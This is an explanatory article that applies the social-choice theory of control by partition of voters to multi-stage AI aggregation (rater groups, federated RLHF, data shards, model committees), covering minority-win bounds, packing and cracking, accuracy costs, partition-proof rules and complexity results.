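# Partitioning raters, data shards or model committees to steer multi-stage AI aggregation

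## Aggregating in two stages, and who draws the groups

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems combine inputs from several sources, such as people's comparisons of a model's answers, models' grades of other models, or separate stores of training data. Designers often do this in two stages. They divide the inputs into groups and obtain a result from each, then combine those results. The choice of groups can change the final outcome even when every input stays the same. Computational social choice, which uses computer science to study voting rules, has analysed this way of influencing outcomes since 1992 under the name *control by partition of voters*.

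Suppose nine raters choose between two responses, A and B. Five prefer A and four prefer B, so A wins a count of all nine. If the raters are instead split into three groups of three, and each group casts one vote for its majority's choice, B can win without any rater changing their vote. This happens if two of B's supporters are in the first group, two are in the second and none are in the third. B then wins the first two groups 2–1, A wins the third 3–0, and B wins overall by two groups to one.

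There are 280 ways to divide nine people into three groups of three, and B wins in 60 of them. B would therefore win about 21% of the time if the groups were drawn at random, but every time if someone who knew the votes chose the groups to favor B. Social choice theorists call the mismatch between the overall vote and the grouped result the referendum paradox, or compound majority paradox, and it can occur without anyone manipulating the groups. Wilson and Pritchard (2012), in *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis*, give its probability as 0.125 for three equal districts with very many voters, if every possible tally within a district is equally likely.

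Published research on AI pipelines includes both proofs about this kind of control and measurements of systems that use groups, but no documented case of anyone deliberately partitioning a pipeline's inputs to rig the result.

### The parts of a two-stage pipeline

A two-stage pipeline consists of the inputs, a partition that places every input in exactly one group, a first-stage rule, whatever each group passes on, and a second-stage rule. In the example, the inputs are nine votes, both rules are majority, and each group passes on the name of its winner.

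If the groups had sent their vote counts (1–2, 1–2 and 3–0), adding them up would have given the original 5–4 total, and A would have won under any partition. A group that sends only the winner's name discards its margin, so a 3–0 victory counts no more than a 2–1 victory.

If each group reports the share of its members who prefer B, and the groups are equal in size, the average of those shares equals the share among all nine raters, so the partition has no effect. With unequal groups, the average can change. If two of B's supporters each form their own group and the other seven raters form a third, the shares for B are 100%, 100% and 29%, which average 76%. Weighting each group by its size would correct this distortion, but no weighting would correct a second-stage rule that takes the minimum across groups. Under that rule, a response scores only as well as it does with the group that likes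 it least, so a minority's dislike may determine the score if the minority has its own group but have little effect otherwise.

A *pooled rule* counts all inputs together, with no groups. Under a *group-vote rule*, each group reaches a result, which counts as one vote in the second stage. *Manipulating Districts to Win Elections* (2020) gives the general form, in which one voting rule picks each district's winner and another picks the overall winner from among them. *Gerrymandering* (2019) lists the electoral college in US presidential elections as a real example.

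A *run-off rule* gives the groups less power, because each group only nominates its own winner and all the voters then choose among the nominees. No grouping of the nine raters can elect B under this rule. A leads overall, so A must lead in at least one group, which puts A in the final, where it wins 5–4.

With three candidates, the run-off rule loses that protection, and the treatment of ties matters. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005), in *Anyone but Him*, give an example with five voters and plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first places wins. Two voters rank the candidates A, B, C; two rank them B, A, C; and one ranks them C, A, B, so four of the five put C last. If C's lone supporter is in one group and the other four voters are in the second, C wins the first group while A and B tie in the second. Under the *ties-eliminate* convention, a group's tied winners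 are all eliminated, so C is the only finalist and wins. Under *ties-promote*, all tied winners advance, and C comes last in the final with one vote.

The *chair* is whoever chooses the partition. In the voting literature this is an official who runs an election, but in a pipeline it may be a designer, an operator, an algorithm or an AI system. A chair exercises *constructive* control by picking a partition to make a particular candidate win, and *destructive* control by picking one to stop a particular candidate from winning. Ties can also help with destructive control. If the example above had one voter who ranks B first instead of two, A would win a pooled count with two first places against one each for B and C. A chair could stop A by pairing one A supporter with the B supporter and the other with the C supporter. Both groups would tie, and under ties-eliminate nobody would reach the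 final.

The standard model divides voters into two groups of any size. In *More Natural Models of Electoral Control by Partition*, Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2014) object that this would let a chair split a state of 100 million people into one district of three voters and another containing everyone else. They add versions with groups of equal size, with more than two groups, and with sets of voters who must stay together. Different versions suit different AI pipelines. Electoral districts usually have to be connected on a map, whereas a designer who assigns raters or data files to groups often faces no such limit.

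### Where AI pipelines take this form

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards responses that people prefer. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) explains that raters first compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, typically a neural network, which gives any response a numerical score that matches those choices as well as possible. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The basic version pools every rater's comparisons to fit one reward model. When raters disagree, fitting the model already aggregates their preferences, though in a way that Conitzer and colleagues consider opaque or flawed.

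Federated learning trains a model on data that stay in separate places. The holders of the data, called clients, may be phones or hospitals. In the most common scheme, which Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) describe in *Federated Learning in Practice*, each client adjusts a copy of the shared model using its own data and sends back only the adjustment. A server then combines the adjustments into a new shared model. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes the same arrangement as an inner loop on the clients and an outer loop on the server. Each client is a group here, and it passes on a change to a model. Averaging these changes after several rounds of local training does not generally produce the same model as training on all the data together.

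Four kinds of pipeline have the two-stage form:

- **Rater pools.** In the design that Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) test in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, each demographic or preference group scores the model's responses with its own reward model, and a server merges the group scores into a single reward.
- **Opinion clusters.** Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, sorted members of the public into groups by how they voted on proposed rules for a chatbot, then ranked each rule by multiplying the estimated shares of agreement in the groups, a score known as *group-aware consensus*.
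- **Data shards.** Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split a training set into disjoint parts, or *shards*, train one classifier on each, and let the classifiers vote.
- **Model committees.** *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a system of nested groups of language-model agents, in which representatives carry forward the majority answer of their own group.

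A panel of several models can still aggregate in a single stage. The nine model judges that Kohli (2026) examines in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* come from seven model families, but all nine vote in one pooled majority. The panel would become a group-vote system if it first combined the votes within each family into one answer.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that collective decisions arise throughout the development process, from data collection to deployment, while a few people typically make the consequential design choices centrally. It also matters when the groups are formed. Groups can exist before anyone gives feedback, as when each country forms one, or designers can form them afterwards from the feedback itself. Conitzer and colleagues draw this distinction when discussing how to give each group its own AI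 system, but it also applies to partition control, because a chair who forms groups afterwards may already know how people voted.

### Other ways to change the result

A chair can change a collective decision by adding or removing raters as well as by partitioning them. To make B win under the pooled rule, the chair could recruit two more raters who prefer B, for a 6–5 result, or dismiss two who prefer A, for 4–3. Partitioning keeps all nine raters and their votes. All three methods are forms of control, since they alter the structure of the election without changing the votes of the raters who take part. *Manipulation and Control Complexity of Schulze Voting* (2012) compares adding voters to voter registration drives, removing them to voter suppression, and partitioning them to gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts for advantage.

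The chair could instead change the weights. If each of B's supporters counted for one and a half votes, B would win 6–5. Unequal weights may be justified. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers might give more weight to experienced raters, or less to raters who influence one another. But unequal weights violate anonymity, the principle that an outcome should not depend on which voter cast which ballot. A group-vote rule can violate it too, even without explicit weights. If one of B's supporters in the first group swaps ballots with an A supporter in the third, B loses the first group and still loses the third, so A wins overall, although the vote total is still 5–4.

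Insincere voting, which the literature calls manipulation, differs from all of these because the voters do it, not the chair. With two candidates and a pooled majority, nobody gains by it, since a vote for the less preferred response can only help that response. Numerical ratings are more vulnerable. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a rater who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. By reporting 0 instead of 3, this rater lowers the average from 5 to 4, which is closer to the 3 they wanted. The median would be 6 either way. But even under a rule that resists insincere voting, a chair can still exploit how honest votes are grouped.

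In practice the categories can overlap. *GroupDebate* (2024) randomly assigns language-model agents to groups. The agents argue within their groups, read summaries from the other groups, and then vote in a single pool. Because the vote is pooled, the grouping cannot distort the count, but it can still affect the answer by determining which arguments each agent reads before voting. The grouping can therefore change the votes themselves, which the theory of control by partition takes as fixed.

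### Ordinary reasons for grouping

Most designers who group their inputs do so for reasons unrelated to steering the result, the most obvious being to reduce computation. When every agent in a debate reads every other agent's output, the amount of text read this way grows with the square of the number of agents. Splitting the agents into groups divides that amount by roughly the number of groups, though exchanging summaries between groups adds a smaller amount back. *GroupDebate* reports using up to 51.7% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and improving accuracy by as much as 25% on one benchmark. The experiments used GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current systems, but the reason grouping saves tokens does not depend on the model.

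Federated learning was created to protect privacy. Raw data stay with the client, and secure aggregation can be added to ensure that a server which follows the protocol sees only the combined update from many clients. Daly and colleagues report that Google has trained and launched more than thirty language models for its phone keyboard using federated learning with formal privacy guarantees. When each phone is a client, the devices already define the partition, so the chair has little to decide. The chair has more choice when a client represents a whole population. Srewa and colleagues treat each country in an international opinion survey as one client, and their framework would also allow groups by age, region or political leaning.

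Grouping can also protect minorities, whom the majority may outvote in a pooled count. Suppose a large opinion group makes up 80% of participants and a small one 20%. A proposal supported by 95% of the large group and 10% of the small group has 78% support overall, so it beats a proposal with 70% support in each group in a pooled count. Group-aware consensus reverses the order because it multiplies the groups' support rates. The first proposal scores 0.95 × 0.10, or about 0.10, and the second scores 0.70 × 0.70, or 0.49. Huang and colleagues say they use this score to protect against the "tyranny of the majority". The method is meant to produce such reversals here, so a difference between the grouped and pooled results is not in itself a sign of abuse.

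Having groups does not guarantee the protection. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) find that a plain average of group rewards leaves the worst-served group behind, while taking the minimum helps that group but lowers overall performance. Their alternative gives more weight to groups that the model has served badly so far, and raised the worst-served group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging. The groups in these tests were survey populations whose preferences a small model predicted, so the result is more about the aggregation method than about how satisfied actual people would be.

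The remaining reason is robustness to bad data. An attacker who inserts corrupted examples into a training set can spoil a classifier trained on all of it. If each example enters only one shard, a single bad example can change at most one classifier's vote. Each switched vote narrows the winner's lead by at most two, so a lead of ten votes survives any four inserted examples, whatever they contain. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the classification of at least half the test images against more than 500 inserted images; on CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, the figure was nine. The guarantee relies on each group having one vote however lopsided its contents, which is also what let B win among the nine raters. It also requires a fixed way of assigning examples to shards. Levine and Feizi use a hash function, which computes the shard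 from the example alone, so an attacker cannot move an example to another shard by adding or reordering others.

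## How grouping lets a minority win

Among the nine raters, B won with four supporters. Three would have been too few, because B had to win two groups of three and needed two votes in each. The same count works for larger panels. Suppose a group-vote rule has *k* groups of *m* raters, with both numbers odd so that two options can never tie. B needs (*k* + 1)/2 of the groups and (*m* + 1)/2 of the raters in each of them, and it needs no support anywhere else. The smallest minority that can win is therefore

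(*k* + 1)/2 × (*m* + 1)/2.

With three groups of five, a minority can win with 6 of the 15 raters, by taking three votes in each of two groups. The minimum is 9 of 25 raters for five groups of five, and 25 of 81 for nine groups of nine. For *k* groups of *m* raters, where both numbers are odd, the minimum share is ¼ × (1 + 1/*k*) × (1 + 1/*m*). This approaches but never reaches one quarter as the groups become larger and more numerous, because winning requires just over half the votes in just over half the groups.

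*Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (Böttcher and Kernell, 2021) shows that, for a fixed number of raters, the minimum number needed to win is lowest when the number of groups equals their size. For *N* raters in *k* groups of *m*, the formula for this minimum multiplies out to (*N* + *k* + *m* + 1)/4. Since *k* × *m* is fixed at *N*, the sum *k* + *m* is smallest when the two are equal.

With more tiers, B can win with less than a quarter of the raters. Suppose raters vote in groups of three, those groups vote in groups of three, and so on. Each tier multiplies the share B needs by two thirds, so after *n* tiers B needs (2/3)ⁿ of the raters, which is 8 out of 27 after three tiers and 16 out of 81 after four.

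| How 81 raters vote | Fewest supporters who can win | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled count | 41 | 51% |
| 3 groups of 27, or 27 groups of 3 | 28 | 35% |
| 9 groups of 9 | 25 | 31% |
| Four tiers of threes | 16 | 20% |

After thirteen tiers, 8,192 voters could outvote the rest of an electorate of about 1.6 million. In *Equitable Voting Rules*, Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2018) show that, in general, roughly *n*^0.63 out of *n* voters can be enough. They also show that no rule that gives all *n* voters the same role can let fewer than √*n* of them decide the outcome. Voters have the same role if, for any two of them, some reshuffling of the whole electorate puts one in the other's place and never changes a result. Equal groups meet this standard, and if everyone votes at random, each voter is equally likely to cast the deciding vote. This equality does not protect against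 a chair who already knows the votes, and Bartholdi and colleagues treat resistance to manipulation as a separate question.

Unequal groups let a much smaller minority win than equal groups do. Bartholdi and colleagues give the case of 1,000 voters in three groups, where voters 1 and 2 each form a group and the other 998 form the third. Voters 1 and 2 can then outvote everyone else. Milder inequality also reduces the number of supporters needed. If 15 raters are split into groups of three, three and nine, B can win with four supporters, two in each small group, whereas three groups of five would require six.

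A designer might try to repair this by weighting each group's vote by its size. With groups of three, three and nine, the group of nine then decides alone, so five supporters inside it are enough. That is more than the four needed without weights but fewer than the six needed with equal groups. Size weights ensure that B again needs more than a quarter of all raters, because the winning groups must contain more than half the raters and B must have more than half the votes in each. They don't restore majority rule, since a group of nine that splits 5–4 still counts as nine votes for B.

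### Packing and cracking

The chair reaches these minimums by *packing and cracking*, which means packing some opponents into a few groups that they win by a wide margin and spreading the rest across groups that they narrowly lose. Suppose nine of 25 raters prefer B and the other sixteen prefer A. The chair makes three groups with three B supporters and two A supporters each, then fills two more groups with the remaining ten A supporters. B wins the first three groups 3–2 and loses the other two 5–0. All nine B votes are in groups that B wins, while six A votes are in groups that A loses and another four are more than A needs to win its two groups.

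*Fair Division and Redistricting* (Landau and Su, 2014) advises a party drawing districts to win each one by a little or lose it by a lot. A party with X% of the votes can then take just under 2X% of the districts, if no geographical limits apply. *Political Districting without Geography* (Benadè, Ho-Nguyen and Hooker, 2021) shows that, with equal districts, a party with 41% of the voters can win eight seats out of ten, and one with 26% can win a majority of a legislature, given enough seats. The districts packed with the opponent's voters need not look extreme. To win six seats out of ten with 40% support, a party needs only slim majorities in six districts, which leaves the opponent with a little over 75% on average in the other four.

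Geography usually keeps real parties from reaching these figures. Benadè and colleagues mention Massachusetts, where about 30% of voters are Republicans but are spread so evenly that nobody can draw a Republican district under the state's rules. Without such limits, and with only two options, planning the groups takes little more than sorting the raters by their votes. Extra candidates or restrictions can make it much harder to find groups that work.

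A partition drawn for other reasons can produce the same reversal, but it isn't designed to favor B. If B's 40% support is spread evenly over ten equal groups, B loses all ten. A chair who packs and cracks can win seven for B with the same voters. A minority therefore has as much reason to worry about an even spread as the majority has to worry about packing. Landau and Su note that, without geographical limits, the midpoint between a party's worst and best results is roughly its share of the vote. A partition drawn for other reasons may produce any result in that range, depending on how opinions line up with the groups.

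Winning by one vote is also fragile, because a single wrong prediction can lose a group. In *The Economics of Partisan Gerrymandering*, Kolotilin and Wolitzky (2020) distinguish a chair's uncertainty about how each individual will vote from uncertainty about whether opinion as a whole will shift. If individual uncertainty dominates, the best plan still packs opponents and spreads more favorable voters over stronger districts. If uncertainty about a general shift dominates, the chair does better to pack moderates together and match strong supporters with strong opponents. Precinct results from US House elections in 2016, 2018 and 2020 show much more uncertainty about individuals than about a general shift, and in those conditions simple packing and cracking comes close to the best plan. Whether the same balance holds for paid raters or language models is an open question.

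### What grouping costs in accuracy

A minority win raises a question of fairness when raters disagree about taste, and also one of accuracy when the question has a correct answer. In the simplest case, Condorcet's jury theorem shows that if voters judge independently and each is right with the same probability above one half, the majority of a larger pool is more likely to be right. Letting the minority sometimes win will usually make the result less accurate, because under these conditions the minority is more often wrong.

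Böttcher and Kernell calculate the effect one tier at a time. If each member of a group of *m* is right with probability *p*, the group's majority is right with probability

*g*(*p*) = Σ C(*m*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = (*m* + 1)/2 to *m*,

where C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *m*. The output then becomes the input for the next tier. For groups of three the formula reduces to 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If nine raters are each right 60% of the time, a group of three is right 64.8% of the time, and a majority of three such groups 71.6% of the time. A pooled majority of the nine is right 73.3% of the time.

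The gap of 1.8 points comes from the reversal in the nine-rater example. Exactly five raters are right in 25.1% of cases, and grouping overturns that correct majority 21% of the time. Exactly four are right in 16.7% of cases, and grouping lets that correct minority win, also 21% of the time. Grouping therefore changes 5.4% of all decisions from right to wrong and 3.6% from wrong to right.

Böttcher and Kernell prove that, under these assumptions, the pooled majority is more accurate than the tiered one for any number of tiers above one and any probability strictly between one half and one. The statistician Philip Boland had obtained the result for two tiers in 1989. When the probability is below one half, the tiered majority is more accurate, because the minority is then more likely to be right.

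The loss is greatest when the number of groups equals the size of each group, which is also the arrangement that lets the smallest minority win. Kao and Couzin (2019), in *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, found this pattern in numerical work on animal groups. Böttcher and Kernell then proved it for large electorates and checked it numerically for small ones. The number and size of the groups matter less than whether raters are grouped at all. With 81 raters who are each right 60% of the time, a pooled majority is right about 97% of the time and nine groups of nine about 94%. Three groups of 27 would improve on the nine groups by less than a percentage point.

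Kao and Couzin express the loss as an *effective group size*, the size of a pooled group that would be equally accurate. By this measure, the nine grouped raters are more accurate than a pooled panel of seven, which is right 71.0% of the time, but less accurate than a pooled panel of nine. They find that the proportion lost grows with the size of the whole group, and that when each subgroup has one vote, the loss is greater if the subgroups are unequal in size. They attribute the loss to the minority in each subgroup having no influence on the next stage.

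These results depend on voters being independent and equally competent, and grouping can help when either condition fails. In an example from Böttcher and Kernell, abstention leaves three voters in each of two groups and five in a third. Members of the small groups are right with probability *p*, and members of the large one with probability 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.9, the group-vote rule is right 94.5% of the time in their model, and the pooled majority only 68.5%. Pooling sets the five poor voters against six good ones, while grouping gives those five only one of three group votes.

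Most of that gain comes from correcting for turnout, which a pooled count can also do. If it gave each of the six good voters a weight of 5/3, to make up for the people who stayed home, it would be right 92.6% of the time. The example also requires the more competent group to abstain more. Böttcher and Kernell find that pooling is still better when groups differ in turnout but all voters are equally competent.

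Shared information is the other exception. Kao and Couzin simulate 51 animals, each of which follows either a private cue that is right 65% of the time or a common cue that is right half the time. Because the common cue sways many animals at once, a pooled group of only five would be most accurate. Splitting the 51 into six single animals and one block of 45 improves their accuracy to about that of a pooled group of 18. When subgroups are evenly sized, having √*N* of them loses the most accuracy if judgments are independent but often gives the highest accuracy if they are correlated. This matters for committees of models with shared errors.

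### Rules that leave the chair no power

Some rules give the same answer under every partition, and *An axiomatic theory of political representation* (Chambers 2005) provides a test for them. The test applies the rule within each group, replaces every member's input with the group's result, and applies the rule again to the full list. If the answer always matches the one from the original inputs, the chair cannot change it by regrouping. Because each group's result appears once per member, the test weights groups by size.

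Grouping does not change the mean if each group's result is weighted by the group's size. A group's mean multiplied by its size is the group's total, and the totals add up to the same sum however the chair draws the groups. The geometric mean also stays the same under this weighting. For example, the geometric mean of 1, 4 and 16 is 4. Grouping the first two numbers gives 2, and counting that result twice gives the geometric mean of 2, 2 and 16, which is again 4. Counting it only once would give about 5.7.

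Marichal and Teheux (2014), in *Barycentrically associative and preassociative functions*, distinguish this property from a simpler one that sums have, where a single total can stand in for the whole group. Log-likelihoods, which measure how well a model fits data by the logarithm of the probability it gives them, have the simpler property when observations are independent, because each observation then adds one term to a sum. In a model where every rater prefers B with probability *q*, the nine votes have log-likelihood 4 log *q* + 5 log(1 − *q*) under any partition. Each group must report its subtotal for every value of *q* under consideration, because its best value of *q* alone doesn't show how many votes lie behind it.

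Other common ways of combining group results do depend on the partition. For the same nine raters, four of whom prefer B, the table shows the results of combining the groups' shares of support for B.

| Second-stage rule | Groups with 2/3, 2/3 and 0/3 for B | Groups with 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3 for B | Groups with 1/1, 1/1 and 2/7 for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size-weighted mean | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Unweighted mean | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
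| Median | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Minimum | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Product | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

The results from the median, minimum and product change even between the two partitions into equal groups. For the minimum and the product, this happens because the first stage takes a mean. A minimum used at both stages gives the same result for any partition, since the lowest of the groups' lowest scores is the lowest score overall. Likewise, a product of products is the product of all the inputs. But designers who average within groups first usually do so to protect minorities, and the same design gives the chair power over the result.

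Using the same rule at every stage isn't enough either. Majority voting fails because a group can report only A or B. Chambers proves in *Consistent representative democracy* that, with finitely many options, any rule that passes the test, treats voters alike and respects unanimous votes must let each voter veto certain options. With two options, for example, the rule might be that B wins only if everybody votes for it. A single vote for A would then make A win under any partition, but few designers would want that rule.

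If groups can report intermediate values, more rules pass the test. Chambers draws on a 1930 theorem by Kolmogorov and Nagumo about rules that treat voters alike, return the shared value when everyone agrees, and respond continuously and positively to every input. Among these, the rules that pass the test are exactly the quasi-arithmetic means, which transform each input, take the ordinary mean and then reverse the transformation. The geometric mean, for example, uses the logarithm as its transformation.

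Some of these means can approximate majority voting as closely as a designer likes. In one version of Chambers's construction, a group that favors B by 2–1 reports 0.993, while a group with no votes for B reports 0. Combining 0.993, 0.993 and 0 gives 0.009, so A wins, as in the pooled count. Although the reports are close to all-or-nothing verdicts, their decimals preserve each group's margin, with 0.993 standing for two thirds support for B and 1 for unanimity. Rounding the reports to 1, 1 and 0 would remove that information, and the same calculation would give 0.993, so B would win.

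Rankings are harder to protect. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (Mori, 2026) proves that with four or more options, no rule for combining voters' rankings into a single ranking can pass the test while treating voters alike, treating options alike and respecting unanimous preferences. The proof assumes an unlimited supply of potential voters. Mori reaches the same conclusion for three or more options when voters also express how strongly they prefer one option to another, provided their utility scales have no common unit.

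The Borda count, which gives an option points for its position in each ranking, is one of the rules that fail. Suppose one rater puts X above all other options, another is indifferent between all of them, and a third puts Y above all others. X and Y tie when all three ratings are counted together. But if the chair groups the indifferent rater with X's supporter, that group ranks X first, its ranking counts twice, and X wins. If the group had reported its points instead, X and Y would still have tied. So Mori's theorem doesn't rule out a safe pipeline, but the groups must pass on more than a ranking.

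Some voting rules that fail Chambers's test, such as majority voting and the Borda count, still satisfy a weaker condition, the consistency property associated with the economist Peyton Young. This means that if every group chooses X, the pooled vote also chooses X. Any rule that passes the test and respects unanimity has this property, because replacing all the votes with X leaves a unanimous vote for X. Under majority voting, if B has a majority in every group, it must have a majority overall, so a chair working for a minority always has to give up at least one group.

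Consistency applies only when the groups agree on a winner, and a chair can usually arrange for them to disagree. Suppose ten voters use plurality, and four choose A, three choose B and three choose C. A wins the pooled count. But if the chair puts two A supporters with all of B's and the other two with all of C's, A loses both groups 3–2. A would then not reach the final under a run-off rule, even though plurality satisfies consistency.

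A designer could raise the support B needs by requiring it to win more than a bare majority of the groups. If B must win two thirds of a set of equal groups, it needs more than a third of the raters, and if it must win all of them, it needs more than half. But this only protects against a chair who favors B. Suppose nine raters are split into three groups of three, and A wins unless B wins every group. A chair who favors A can then block B by putting two A supporters in the same group, even if the other seven raters all prefer B.

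## How hard it is to find a winning partition

When there are more than two candidates, or limits on who can be grouped with whom, finding a winning partition can become a problem that no known algorithm solves quickly in every case. Researchers in computational social choice have long treated this difficulty as a possible defence against control.

### The control problem

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick posed the problem in their 1992 paper *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* The chair has a favorite candidate and knows all the candidates and every voter's ballot. The question is whether some division of the voters into two groups makes the favorite the only winner under the run-off rule, where all the voters choose among the groups' nominees.

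Hemaspaandra and colleagues added the destructive version, in which a tie for first place is enough to stop a candidate. The 1992 paper's positive result on plurality voting required the chair to find a partition in which neither group tied. Hemaspaandra and colleagues let groups tie and introduced the ties-eliminate and ties-promote conventions.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as the square or the cube. If that number grows as the cube, doubling the input multiplies it by eight. Trying every division of the voters into two groups is far slower, because each extra voter doubles the number of divisions to check.

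Checking a single partition is easy because it takes only a few vote counts. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

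A voting rule is *immune* to a type of control if the chair can never succeed. Vulnerable and resistant rules both let the chair succeed in some elections. A rule is *vulnerable* if a polynomial-time algorithm can tell whether the chair can succeed in a given election, and *resistant* if that question is NP-complete.

### A worked example

Suppose nine voters rank three candidates as follows.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
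|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Q | P | R |
| 3 | P | Q | R |
| 2 | R | Q | P |

Q wins a pooled plurality count with four first places to P's three and R's two. Q also beats P 6–3 and R 7–2 head to head. A chair who favors P can group P's three supporters with two of Q's, so that P wins that group 3–2. In the other group, Q and R tie with two votes each. Under ties-eliminate, P is the only finalist and wins. Under ties-promote, all three candidates reach the final, and Q wins it 4–3–2.

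No other partition would elect P under ties-promote. Q wins any final that includes both P and Q, so the chair has to keep Q out. For that, another candidate must get more first places than Q in each group. This would take at least six first places, but P and R have only five between them. If a third voter ranked R first, the chair could succeed under either convention. P would beat Q 3–2 in one group, R would beat Q 3–2 in the other, and P would beat R 7–3 in the final.

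Hemaspaandra and colleagues' algorithm for ties-eliminate finds the partition in the example without trying every partition. Each group sends at most one nominee to the final, so a candidate P who trails in the pooled count can win in only two ways. Either the other group nominates someone whom P beats in the final, or two of P's rivals tie in the other group and eliminate each other. The algorithm puts all of P's supporters in one group, then checks, for each possible rival or pair of rivals, whether the remaining votes can be divided to produce one of these outcomes.

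For the second way, let D be the tied rival with fewer first places overall, and let *s*(X) be candidate X's total number of first places. Every candidate except P must have fewer first places than P in P's group and no more than D in the other group, so none of them can have more than *s*(P) + *s*(D) − 1 in total. In the example, D is R and the limit is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, which is exactly Q's total. The number of pairs to check grows with the square of the number of candidates, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

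Blocking a plurality leader under ties-eliminate can be simpler still. The chair can always block the leader if the next two candidates together have at least as many first places. The chair arranges the two groups so that one of these candidates ties with the leader in the first group and the other ties with or beats the leader in the second. Here P and R together have five first places to Q's four, so the chair can stop Q.

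### Why two candidates are different

The run-off rule protected A among the nine raters in the first example, and it protects the pooled majority in every two-candidate election. Suppose A has *a* votes and B has *b*, with *a* > *b*, and the partition gives them *a*₁ and *b*₁ in the first group and *a*₂ and *b*₂ in the second. If A led in neither group, then *a*₁ ≤ *b*₁ and *a*₂ ≤ *b*₂, and adding these inequalities would give *a* ≤ *b*, which contradicts *a* > *b*. So A wins at least one group outright and reaches the final under either tie convention. In the final, A is either unopposed or beats B by *a* votes to *b*. The same argument works for any number of groups.

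Under plurality voting, this protection also covers any candidate whom more than half of all voters rank first, however many rivals there are. That candidate wins a majority in at least one group and again in the final. Rothe and Schend (2012), in *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting*, use this fact to discard cases where no partition can work before they search for one. In the example, Q could be attacked because only four of the nine voters ranked it first.

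B could win under the group-vote rule because that rule has no final round in which all the raters vote. A pipeline that compares two responses at a time could prevent this by letting all the raters decide between the groups' nominees, but the groups would then have no effect on the result.

### Which rules are hard to control

Hemaspaandra and colleagues compare plurality with two other rules. In approval voting, each voter approves or disapproves of each candidate, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. In Condorcet voting, a candidate wins only by beating every other candidate head to head, so sometimes nobody wins.

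Later work covers more rules. *Complexity of Control by Partition of Voters and of Voter Groups* (Maushagen and Rothe, 2017) completes the results for veto voting, in which each voter votes against one candidate and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. *The Last Voting Rule Is Home* (Maushagen and Rothe, 2020) does the same for maximin voting, which scores each candidate by its worst head-to-head result. In the table, "easy" means a polynomial-time algorithm exists and "hard" means the problem is NP-complete.

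| Voting rule | Making a candidate win, ties-eliminate | Making a candidate win, ties-promote | Stopping a candidate, ties-eliminate | Stopping a candidate, ties-promote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Easy | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| Veto | Easy | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| Approval | Hard | Hard | Easy | Easy |
| Condorcet (never ties) | Hard | Hard | Easy | Easy |
| Maximin | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |

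Under plurality, the difficulty depends on the tie convention. Ties-promote lets any number of candidates advance from one group, so the chair has to choose a whole set of finalists. Hemaspaandra and colleagues prove that this is hard by turning hitting set, a known NP-complete problem, into an election. The hitting set problem is to choose at most *k* people so that each of several overlapping teams includes at least one of them.

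The election has two major candidates, C and W, and one minor candidate for each person. C leads the pooled count, and the chair wants W to win. The chair forms a small group from one supporter of W and one supporter of each minor candidate that it wants in the final. W and these minor candidates tie with one vote each, so they all advance, while C wins the other group.

In the final, voters whose favorite is missing support their next choice. W gains two voters for each minor candidate missing from the final, so the chair wants few minor candidates there. But each team has a block of voters who rank its members first and C next, and if no member of the team reaches the final, the whole block votes for C. W wins exactly when the final has at most *k* minor candidates and at least one member of every team, so a fast way to find the partition would also solve hitting set quickly.

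Stopping a candidate is easier under approval and Condorcet voting because the chair needs only two rivals, each of whom can deny the candidate one group. In an example from Hemaspaandra and colleagues, seven voters rank three candidates:

- two rank them C, A, B, and one ranks them C, B, A;
- one ranks them A, C, B, and one ranks them B, C, A;
- one ranks them A, B, C, and one ranks them B, A, C.

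C beats both A and B 4–3, so C wins the pooled election. The chair can put one of the voters who rank C, A, B in a group with the voter who ranks A, C, B. A and C tie in that group, so it has no Condorcet winner. Among the other five voters, B beats both A and C 3–2, so B is the only finalist.

The chair can find such a partition by going through the pairs of rivals. A pair works if the number of voters who rank C above both, minus the number who rank C below both, is no more than the number who rank C between them. The pair in this example works because 3 − 2 is less than 2. A similar method works for approval voting. Hemaspaandra and colleagues corrected part of their proof for that rule in March 2026, and the result still stands.

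### Restrictions on the groups

Erdélyi and colleagues show that requiring the two groups to be equal in size gives little protection. The chair may have to plan more carefully, but partitioning the voters under plurality with ties-eliminate remains easy, and the hard cases for plurality, approval and Condorcet voting remain hard.

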